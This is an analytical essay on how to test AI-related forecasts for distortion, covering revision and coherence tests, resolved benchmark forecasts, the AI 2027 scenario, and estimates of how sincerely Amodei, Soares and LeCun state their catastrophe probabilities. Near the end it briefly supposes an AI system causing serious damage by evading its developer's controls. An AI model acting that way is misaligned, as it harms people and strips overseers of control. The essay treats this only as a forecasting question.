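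One path like this is weak evidence, since a sincere forecaster could easily receive two pieces of news that later proved wrong. For a single resolved question with a forecast that starts at 30%, Augenblick and Rabin's limit on movement is about 2.5, and it would take more than 60 swings of 20 points to reach it. They believe the true limit is much lower, but in practice the test requires many questions. The test statistic, Z, is the average excess per revision divided by its standard error. As a rule of thumb, they use it only when total movement is at least 3, or about 19 paths like the one above.

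They applied the test to 593,218 forecasts of geopolitical events, made by 3,408 people between 2011 and 2014. Movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 20%. For prices of sports bets on the betting exchange Betfair, the excess was only 4.6%.

Incentives probably don't explain the forecasters' 20% excess. The organisers paid them for taking part, regardless of accuracy, so exaggerating their revisions earned them nothing. The excess also seems to be a personal habit. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, a person's excess in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with their excess in the second half.

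Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Someone who revises a forecast after every minor news story could therefore fail the test without wanting attention.

Noise can also cause a failure. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, rounding to the nearest 10% produced 9% too much movement, though in others its effect was small or in the opposite direction. If the last trade in a thin market alternates between the buying and selling price, the market will show movement even when nobody has changed their mind.

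The test can barely detect the kind of distortion that the odds multiplier measures. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds, so a forecaster who always publishes 1.5 times the odds they believe revises exactly like a sincere person who started from the wrong number. Augenblick and Rabin simulated someone who started at 60% when the right starting point was 50%, which is also a multiplier of 1.5. With 100 questions, their test rejected these forecasts 6% of the time, about as often as it rejects sound ones. A check of whether the revisions averaged zero rejected them 52% of the time.

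A forecast that something will happen by a deadline should usually fall as time passes without the event. If an event has a 50% chance of happening within ten years at a steady rate, the forecast should drop to about 46% after a year in which it doesn't happen. The revisions still average zero because the forecast jumps to 100% if the event happens. A long run of small decreases in someone's estimate of an AI catastrophe by a given date isn't evidence of complacency, since sincere updating would produce the same pattern.

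### Spread

Forecasters who copy each other will publish similar numbers and then all miss by much more than they differed. But sincere forecasters also cluster to some extent, because they share public information. In the model that Marinovic and colleagues use, where a is the weight that private analysis deserves against the consensus, sincere forecasts should satisfy

variance between forecasters / average squared error = a

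If the two deserve equal weight and the typical error is 10 years, forecasts should have a standard deviation of about 7 years. Forecasters who shade their forecasts to protect their reputation would reduce the ratio from 0.5 to 0.1, and the standard deviation would fall to about 3 years for the same typical error.

The average error has to come from many questions, because one surprise can make all the forecasters miss at once. A low ratio can also mean that the forecasters had little private information to add. If their analysis deserved a weight of only 10%, even sincere forecasts would have a ratio of 0.1.

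A second calculation can separate these explanations. It compares each forecast's distance from the earlier consensus with the outcome's distance from the same consensus. On average, the two distances should be equal, which is a slope of 1. Shading in the equal-weight example gives a slope of 2, because outcomes land twice as far from the consensus as the forecasts do. For the Business Week economists, who gave their private information about twice the weight it deserved, the slope would be about 0.5.

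Even a slope of 2 cannot prove deliberate shading, because some people sincerely underrate their own analysis. Readers also need individual forecasts for this test, because the medians of two large groups can be close together even if the members of each group disagree widely.

### Coherence

The last test checks whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other. It doesn't require known outcomes, so it also works for forecasts of extinction. An event can't be less likely to happen by a later deadline than by an earlier one. If exactly one of several outcomes must happen, their probabilities have to add up to 100%. And two wordings of the same question should get the same answer.

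Conditional forecasts often obscure how likely forecasters think an event is by a given date. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050. The overall chance of agreement by 2050 is therefore 40% (80% of 50%), not the 50% a reader might infer from the median year. The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039.

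The same survey asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to the top two levels, which are comparable to agriculture or the rise of humans. Combined with the AGI forecast, this implies a roughly 15% chance that AI transforms society that much without most panelists agreeing that AGI exists. The two forecasts are compatible because the definition of AGI is demanding, but the gap is a reason to ask the experts what they have in mind.

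A list of outcomes can distort the answers if it omits a possible outcome. In an earlier survey, which *Introducing LEAP* summarises, the experts' average estimate was 23% for a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI compresses years of research into days and weeks. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objects that respondents could choose from only three scenarios: slow, moderate and rapid.

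The objection matters if a respondent expects something that none of the three scenarios describes. Suppose they put 10% on rapid, 30% on moderate, 30% on slow and 30% on something slower still. If they scale the first three up to total 100%, rapid becomes 14%. If they instead assign each possible future to the nearest scenario, the published 23% would include futures that fall well short of the rapid description.

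Small inconsistencies in a group's figures can be harmless. Suppose three people forecast the same three mutually exclusive outcomes. The first gives them 60%, 30% and 10%, the second gives 10%, 60% and 30%, and the third gives 30%, 10% and 60%. Each person's figures add up to 100%, but the median for every outcome is 30%, so the medians add up to 90%. Consistent forecasts can also all be wrong. Someone who says 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 passes the consistency test whether the true figures are a tenth as high or ten times as high.

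### Forecasts that underestimated AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament provided some of the best-documented resolved forecasts about AI. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities participants assigned to four AI results. MATH tests competition mathematics, MMLU tests exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts.

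| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The results determined what these four questions were, so it is wrong to treat them as ordinary questions that resolved Yes. Doing so would give a Z of 6.2 for the superforecasters and 3.7 for the experts. If each figure is the chance of progress at least as fast as what occurred, a sound forecaster's figures should be spread evenly between 0 and 100% and average 50%. The superforecasters' figures averaged 9.7% and the experts' averaged 24.6%.

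If the four results were independent, sound forecasts would average 9.7% or less about 0.1% of the time, and 24.6% or less about 4% of the time. If all four depended entirely on the general pace of AI progress, they would count as one question, and those chances would rise to about 10% and 25%. The Olympiad question is also included only because AI won gold so early; otherwise it would still be open.

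Other evidence strengthens the case against the superforecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes forecasts that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated benchmark progress by the widest margin, and were still doing so in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had improved. The Metaculus crowd was among the best calibrated. These results aren't fully independent of the earlier study, since both include the MATH benchmark.

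The climate forecasts in the 2022 tournament are evidence against the idea that an incentive to appear sober explains the low numbers. Superforecasters and experts both overestimated the progress of two technologies, which people who wanted to look cautious about technology would not have done. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

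Ordinary error is a better explanation. On many forecasting questions, the safest answer is that little will change, and people who become superforecasters have learned to give it. In this tournament, neither superforecasters nor experts individually beat an algorithm that always predicted no change. Predicting little change would produce large errors on benchmarks where scores rise quickly.

LEAP's experts have also made forecasts that were too low, though by less than the headline scores suggest. In late 2025, their median forecast for the best 2026 score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a test of difficult programming problems, was 14%, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. According to a reader's comment, the test had 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five.

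A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve at least five of 15 about 5% of the time. If ten such models took the test, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one solved five or more. Forecasts of the year's best score therefore need to account for luck as well as ability, and some experts may have forgotten this. Herding is a poor explanation because the forecasters disagreed widely, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030.

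In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. AI could complete 1.5-hour tasks when the survey opened, so the experts' median implied that the length would double about every seven months. It doubled in less than three weeks, when a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. One model release is an imprecise measure of a trend, but AI still had more than seven months to exceed the forecast.

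LEAP's repeated questions also allow a rough test of revisions. On a ten-level scale of AI's effect by 2040, the same superforecasters raised their average rating by 0.39 levels over nine months, and the same experts raised theirs by 0.20. This looks like learning from events. But if both groups keep revising upwards in survey after survey, their revisions would be predictable, which would suggest that they respond too slowly to news.

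Superforecasters had a personal stake in the question of when AI would beat their own forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, disputes the institute's summary of their answers in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that by July 2026, the institute's analysis suggested AI had caught up with them. If superforecasters underestimated AI more on this question than on benchmarks such as MATH, where nobody's job was at stake, that would be evidence that an incentive affected their forecasts.

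### A scenario that ran ahead of progress

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made the opposite error. It describes AI systems taking over AI research and far surpassing humans within about three years. The project later graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, a development the scenario placed at the end of 2027 would arrive around the middle of 2029.

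The grade has obvious weaknesses because the project graded its own work and the measures it could compare all depend on the same underlying trend. Signed calibration can't be used here because a scenario describes one path without giving a probability to each event in it.

The early date may not have been an error in the authors' probabilities. They described 2027 as their single most likely year and said their median dates were later. Arrival times usually have a long tail of late possibilities, which pulls the median past the most likely year. Suppose arrival times follow a lognormal distribution, a common one with this shape, and the median is five years away while the most likely time is 2.6 years away. The chance of arrival before the most likely time is then only 21%. A scenario set at that time will be too early about four times in five, even if its authors are sincere and well calibrated.

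Incentives could still have influenced the story's date, since a scenario set in 2027 attracts more attention than one set in 2030, and the authors wanted to warn people. This would distort how readers understood the forecast, but they could correct for it by using the stated medians. If the authors' probabilities also prove consistently too early, that would suggest an error in the forecasts themselves. Overconfidence in a trend could cause that error as easily as a wish for attention.

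### Metaculus dates for general AI

In 2020, Metaculus users expected the first general AI system in about 50 years. By 2024, their median date had moved nearly 40 years earlier, to the early 2030s. That shift alone is not enough to fail the revision test. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no series of revised dates is suspicious without some measure of how uncertain the forecasters were, because the expected movement in dates equals the expected fall in variance, which has no fixed upper limit.

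Suppose the users' uncertainty in 2020 had a standard deviation of 25 years (a variance of 625). One jump of 38 years has a squared movement of 1,444. Since movement can't be negative and should average no more than 625, sincere forecasters could make a jump that large up to 43% of the time. If the date instead fell the same 38 years in 48 equal monthly steps, the total movement would be only about 30. Steps that small wouldn't be suspicious except for their constant direction, which would have let readers predict each one.

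How the date fell is therefore more informative than how far it fell. Sharp drops after unexpectedly capable models were released would fit users sincerely updating their forecasts. A steady decline in months without news would suggest that users were slow to accept what they already knew, or that they were copying the published median.

Forecasters should move the predicted date back when progress is slower than expected, and also when time passes without the event. If general AI has the same chance of arriving every year, the median arrival date will always be the same number of years away. A forecaster who has said "ten years" for a decade may therefore have been sincere throughout.

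The mix of users may also have changed, so the best comparison uses only those who forecast throughout, as with LEAP. The probability of arrival by a fixed year, such as 2035, is also useful because it stays between 0 and 100% and its uncertainty follows directly from the forecast.

### From capabilities to catastrophe

A good record on AI capabilities is informative about only part of a catastrophe forecast. The probability of a catastrophe from advanced AI by some date is

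P(advanced AI by then) × P(catastrophe, given advanced AI)

Resolved questions about benchmarks mainly test the first term. Suppose a superforecaster gives 20% to the first term and 2% to the second, for an overall probability of 0.4%. If their record shows that they underestimate AI progress, and the first term should be 80%, the overall probability rises to 1.6%. Someone who gives 80% and 10% gets 8%, which is still five times as high, and no benchmark result can settle that difference because it comes from the second term.

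The second term seems to matter a great deal, since the tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% even when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070.

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether its more accurate participants held different views on long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The study could have missed a modest relationship, because with 169 participants a correlation weaker than about 0.15 would not have been significant, and 38 questions measure individual skill imprecisely. Still, the result is evidence against dismissing either the alarmed or the unworried participants as generally poor forecasters.

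Skill at one kind of question may not transfer to another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary questions. The AI systems that the institute tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions. The second term of a catastrophe forecast is a conditional question.

Some of the tournament's questions for 2030 will help with the first term. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%, so the result will favour the experts' forecast by a factor of nine if he does, but the superforecasters' by a factor of only 1.09 if he doesn't.

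Evidence about the second term would have to come from questions such as whether an AI system will cause serious damage by evading its developer's controls within a year of release. Like the markets on lesser disasters, these questions can resolve, but we may learn little from their outcomes about a system that could kill everyone. If forecasters disagree over whether the chance per release is 1% or 5%, finding out who is right will also take about 160 independent releases.

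## Auditing a public figure on AI risk step by step

At an Axios conference in Washington on 17 September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" with AI (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). No market or survey produced the number and nobody can score it, so a reader has to judge it by Amodei's exact words, his incentives, and his other statements and actions.

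### What the 25% refers to

The interviewer had asked for Amodei's "p(doom)", a slang term for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term. In a post reproduced by Windows Central, the question is worded more loosely, as the probability that AI "ends in disaster". Amodei didn't give a deadline or define "really, really badly". He also gave a 75% chance that things go "really, really well", which leaves no probability for anything in between, so he was probably making a rough two-way split.

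Journalists have since given the number a more precise meaning. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes 10% to 25% as Amodei's probability that AI destroys humanity. If humanity dies out in only a third of the bad futures he had in mind, the 25% figure implies about an 8% probability of extinction. Anyone who reads the 25% as a chance of extinction then overstates his estimate by a factor of 3, an error that Amodei's incentives did not cause.

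His earlier statements also limit what we can learn from a single figure. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published three months before the conference, put his estimate at 10–25%. The odds at the top of that range are three times those at the bottom, so he can appear to change his mind when a reporter has only quoted the other end.

He has since stopped giving a number. In a September 2026 CNN interview, quoted in DNA India's *Can AI threaten human survival?*, he said "I used to talk in that kind of way" and that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". He preferred to think of paths, with a very low risk if the industry chooses well and a risk above 10% if it doesn't. The two ways of talking are compatible. For example, if the risk were 5% on the good path and 45% on the bad one, and each path were equally likely, the overall risk would be 25%.

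### Incentives in both directions

Investors and policymakers give Amodei reasons to state a lower number as well as a higher one, but critics usually focus on the reasons to exaggerate. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that critics believe Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would protect them from competitors. Fortune (2025) attributes a similar charge to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and reports that Amodei called it an "outrageous lie".

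| Audience | Reason to state a higher number | Reason to state a lower number |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Dangerous technology sounds powerful and valuable | Danger suggests lawsuits, strict rules and delayed products |
| Customers | A company that discusses risks may seem careful | Businesses may avoid a supplier that fears its own product |
| Recruits | Researchers who worry about AI may want to join | Some will refuse to help build something so dangerous |
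| Regulators | Strict rules may hurt smaller rivals more | Strict rules would also restrict Anthropic |
| Courts | None | Plaintiffs could use the number to show that he knew of the danger |
| People who remember his past statements | A sudden drop would look like a concession to investors | A rise would make it harder to explain why he is still building AI |

Amodei does have a legal incentive. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. Amodei also has a reputation for moderation to protect. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) criticises "doomerism", by which he means treating AI risk in a quasi-religious way.

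Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, and the opening price valued it at about $2 trillion. It has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote, so public shareholders cannot remove Amodei for saying something that lowers the share price. He also gave the 25% figure 14 months before the listing, when the pressure from investors may have been different.

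### Why a motive is not evidence of a shift

A list of motives doesn't show whether Amodei shaded his number, or by how much. Suppose each percentage point he adds to his real estimate benefits him by g, and adding x points harms him by cx², through a bad conscience or the risk of exposure. He then does best by adding g/(2c) points. With g at 1, he adds half a point if c is 1 and 10 points if c is 0.05.

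g may be large given Anthropic's valuation, but the valuation doesn't show whether g is positive, because a higher number might frighten investors. Outsiders also can't measure c. The large sums are therefore a reason to look for shading, but the forecast could be shifted by almost any amount in either direction.

A motive and a sincere belief can also have the same cause. Someone who fears AI may found a company that advertises its caution, then profit when customers come to share the fear. The profit gives the founder a reason to exaggerate a fear that predates the company.

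Executives with similar financial interests also give different answers. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to give a probability that AI will wipe out humanity but said it probably wouldn't happen, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has called himself optimistic while conceding that the underlying risk is "actually pretty high". Owning a stake in a leading AI company evidently doesn't determine the answer, though the three companies may benefit from different public images.

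### How much an interested statement should count

A reader can still learn something from a person with a motive. Suppose the reader starts with a 30% chance that a speaker's worry is sincere. A sincerely worried speaker would give a high figure 90% of the time, and a speaker who isn't worried would give one 60% of the time, because it is good for business. By Bayes' rule, hearing a high figure raises the 30% to

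0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 39%

If an unworried speaker would give a high figure only 10% of the time, the same statement would raise the 30% to 79%. How much the statement should count depends on how often an unworried speaker would make it, and a motive to exaggerate increases that frequency.

But finding a motive should only move the reader back towards 30%. It would take the reader below 30% only if unworried speakers were more likely than worried ones to give high figures, which seems far-fetched. A reader who learns that a speaker profits from alarm therefore has reason to give the statement little weight, but not to conclude that the danger is small.

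Repeating a forecast in more interviews adds very little evidence that it is sincere, because the same incentive could have produced every repetition. If a reader treated ten interviews as independent evidence, each multiplying the odds of sincerity by 1.5, the 30% would rise to 96%, even though the ten together may be barely stronger evidence than one.

These steps test whether Amodei means what he says. Someone can sincerely believe the risk is 25% and still be wrong about the evidence.

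### Statements that seem to go against interest

A statement counts for more if the speaker has something to lose by making it. Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before first selling shares to the public, looks like a good example. In October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The State of AI, a website, had argued a few weeks earlier that talk of extinction had been "unusually cheap" for the company until its officers had to sign such a document.

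The risk section is unusually long. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for the rocket and AI company SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, gives its length as 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta.

Lawyers may instead have written it to protect the company. US law requires companies to disclose risks when they sell shares, and investors who lose money have a weaker case if the company warned them. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Most of Anthropic's 93 pages cover matters such as competition, cyberattacks and staffing.

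In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi even reads the document as playing down the danger, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats controlling AI as a fairly ordinary problem. If a worried company would include the warning 95% of the time and an unworried but well-advised one 80% of the time, the warning raises the probability that the company is worried from 30% to only 34%. The warning also contains no probability, so it can't support a forecast of 25% over one of 5%.

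Statements by Anthropic's staff are harder to explain as legal caution. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, wrote that he thought AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade, and that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw his statement as either a disastrous gaffe or calculated "fear marketing" before the share sale.

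Those two readings imply opposite incentives, so it isn't clear that the statement went against his interest. The shares rose 34% on their first day, but nobody knows how they would have moved without the statement. Investors may also have ignored it because, as thezvi notes, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically if AI kills everyone. The admission that the company has no plan is better evidence than the 10%, because an advertiser would be unlikely to include it.

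### Private remarks and changes of job

If Amodei shades his public number, his private remarks might reveal it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, claimed that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If that is true of Amodei, his 25% is lower than the probability he believes. Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, added that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

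Both men work, or worked, with people who joined a company known for worrying about AI. Those colleagues may reward pessimism, so even private remarks can be biased. Senior staff may worry more because they see unreleased models, because the most worried people joined first, or because they own more shares and gain more from hype. An anonymous staff poll with one precise question would separate some of these explanations. It would work best if employees didn't already have an agreed public number to repeat.

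People who leave a company lose some of their reasons to shade their forecasts, so a change in their number could be informative. NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years* reports that Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, said after leaving that there was a one-in-three chance of AI killing humanity within ten years. He doesn't seem to have published a figure while he worked there, so we can't tell whether his number changed.

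Even a clear jump could have several explanations. Suppose someone said 10% in their last month at a company and 33% in their first month outside it, raising the odds by a factor of 4.5. The employer might have been holding the number down, or the person might have left because new evidence had alarmed them. Or they might have started a career in which people pay to hear warnings. A short gap between the two statements makes new evidence a less likely explanation, because less evidence can arrive in a month than in two years.

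When Coxon resigned, he gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable companies, and if he also lost shares, he gave up a great deal. But people also resign because they are exhausted or have other plans, and his post drew over 110 million views, which would reward anyone who wants influence. His resignation is still good evidence about his own worry, but much weaker evidence about Amodei's.

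### Costly acts by the company

Anthropic has suffered for keeping to some of its stated principles. It refused to give the US military blanket permission to use its models for any lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic has warned investors that the dispute could drive away other customers.

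The refusal was expensive, but it is only weak evidence that Amodei believes the 25%. An expensive act reveals someone's belief about the risk only if people with different beliefs would have acted differently. A person could object to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons while thinking that AI will never threaten humanity. Anthropic may also have expected to win in court, or to gain recruits and customers who admired its position. Suppose Amodei would have refused 60% of the time if he put the risk of catastrophe at 25%, and 40% of the time if he put it at 2%. The refusal then multiplies the odds that he believes 25% rather than 2% by 1.5, the same as the low-stakes statement in the first example above.

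Delaying a model because of safety concerns would be more closely connected. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, so a one-month delay to a model that would have raised revenue by 10% would cost about $570 million. A company might also delay a model because it doesn't work well enough or because the company lacks computing power, and then attribute the delay to caution. The delay would be more convincing if outside evaluators had seen the model, if the company had documented the danger in advance, and if a competitor gained customers in the meantime.

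Amodei has so far mostly made promises. In an essay of 12 September 2026, he argued that slowing down for "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. When Anthropic's shares began trading, he pledged to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down on its own, apart from giving outside evaluators access to its work. The pledge will become evidence when the company has to give something up to keep it.

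Giving up pay can also be informative. Some Anthropic employees have pledged shares to charity, which is a real sacrifice at current share prices. But the company gives them extra votes on certain matters in proportion to their pledges, and people give to charity for many reasons besides fear of AI.

Amodei doesn't appear to have bet on his 25%, and the event is too vague for such a bet to be settled. Bets are more useful for testing related business claims. When the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that there wasn't "a chance in hell" of Anthropic meeting its financial projections, thezvi offered to bet against anyone whose odds matched that confidence. Declining such an offer would be some evidence of bluster, although people also refuse because they dislike gambling or don't trust the other side to pay.

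### A range for Amodei

This evidence supports at most a range of odds multipliers between what Amodei said and what he probably believes. At the upper end, about 3, he would believe 10%, the bottom of his own earlier range, and have quoted the top because it made a stronger warning. At the lower end, about 0.5, he would believe 40% and have softened the number in public, as Coxon says executives do. A multiplier of 1, meaning complete sincerity, is well within this range.

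Publishing a figure from the middle of this range would be a mistake, because the two ends rest on different assumptions about Amodei and there is no evidence that the truth lies halfway between them. The geometric mean of the range is 1.2, which would turn 25% into 21%.

Whether Amodei's 25% is close to the best estimate is a separate question from whether it is distorted. The superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100, which implies odds 87 times lower than his. It would be unfair to treat that gap as a measure of distortion in his forecast, because most of it comes from a different event, a different deadline and a real disagreement about AI.

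### A safety advocate: Nate Soares

Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies how to make advanced AI act as people intend. Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’* reports that he answered "More than 50% that we don't have a decade" when asked whether humans might not be around in ten years. This is much clearer than Amodei's statement because it has an event and a deadline. But "we don't have a decade" could still mean either that everyone will be dead by then or only that it will be too late to prevent that.

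Soares has obvious reasons to give a high number. In 2025 he published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and a 5% estimate would puzzle its readers. MIRI's donors presumably share its fears. But he also has reasons to give a lower number. Officials and mainstream researchers may dismiss someone who sounds extreme, and his deadline is short enough for critics to hold the forecast against him if humanity survives past it.

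He says he doesn't save for retirement and hasn't paid into the pension account from his old job at Google for about a decade. The lack of pension payments is weak evidence, because he left Google in 2014 and people generally can't keep paying into a former employer's plan. His not saving at all is more informative, but it doesn't fit a 50% risk very well. If savings earn 5% a year after inflation, a dollar grows to about $4.32 in 30 years, which is worth about $2.16 on average even with a 50% chance of dying first.

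On that calculation, not saving makes sense only if he puts the risk above about 77% or cares much less about money in old age. He might also expect AI to make any survivors so rich that savings hardly matter, or he may earn too little to save much. Leaving Google for a non-profit is stronger evidence of sincerity, since he did it more than a decade before he could benefit from the book. Still, he may have preferred the research, and a decision from 2014 can't confirm a probability he stated much later.

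A reasonable range for his multiplier is 0.7 to 2.3. A multiplier of 2.3 would mean he believes 30% and added the rest for emphasis. Because "more than 50%" sets only a minimum, he could also believe 60%, which corresponds to 0.7. The range is narrower than Amodei's because his job and savings are both consistent with serious worry, and nobody has claimed that he says something different in private.

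### A sceptic: Yann LeCun

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and the founder of AMI Labs, says that any guess about p(doom) is a wild one but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). He doesn't define doom, set a deadline or give a number, so readers can come away with very different estimates even before they consider his motives. If "a lot less likely" means a tenth as likely, someone who puts the chance of nuclear war on that scale at 1% would infer a 0.1% chance of doom, while someone who puts it at 10% would infer 1%.

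LeCun's incentives deserve the same scrutiny as Amodei's. Investors and customers may be more comfortable with an AI company whose founder thinks the technology is safe, and low risk estimates support lighter regulation. He would also find it embarrassing to admit that the people he has criticised were right. But because he competes with the leading laboratories, he could also gain by calling their systems dangerous and his own safe.

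LeCun's founding of an AI company is little evidence that he isn't worried about AI, because people who fear AI, such as Amodei, also found AI companies. LeCun worked for Meta before he started AMI Labs, but both companies profit from AI, so similar statements from both periods wouldn't reveal whether money had influenced him. An admission that a particular system frightened him would be much more informative, because it would go against his record.

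A reader can't calculate an odds multiplier for a statement that doesn't include a number. A reader who needs a number would do better to ask LeCun for a probability with a date than to invent a figure and correct it.

### Reporting a suspected distortion

| Speaker | Event and deadline | Stated | Odds multiplier | Belief that this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly"; no deadline | 25% | 0.5 to 3 | 10% to 40% |
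| Soares | Humans no longer around; ten years | Over 50% | 0.7 to 2.3 | 30% to 60% |
| LeCun | "Doom", undefined; no deadline | Less than nuclear holocaust | None possible | Unknown |

An auditor should give the reasons for each end of a range, so that a reader who rejects Coxon's claim about executives, for example, can raise Amodei's lower limit from 0.5 to 1 without changing the rest. Naming the evidence that would narrow the range, such as an anonymous staff poll or a costly delay, also helps.

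Nobody knows nearly enough to correct a public figure's forecast to a single number. Chen and colleagues learned their correction for personal goals from 11,435 earlier Manifold markets, but it improved the Brier score by only 1.5%, and the 95% interval for the change included zero. A small gain is expected, because removing an average excess of 4.4 percentage points improves the score by only about 0.044², or 0.002.

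Correcting a larger distortion would help more, if the reader knew its size. Cutting a 25% forecast to 10% improves the expected Brier score by 0.15², or 0.0225, if the right probability is 10%, but worsens it by the same amount if the right probability is 25%. None of Amodei's catastrophe forecasts have resolved, so the reader can't learn from his record which case applies.

The range may still be enough. All of it is above 5%, so a reader can conclude that Amodei thinks the danger is higher than that. But the range extends to both sides of 20%, so a reader who wants to know whether he thinks the danger is above 20% can't tell, and should say so.
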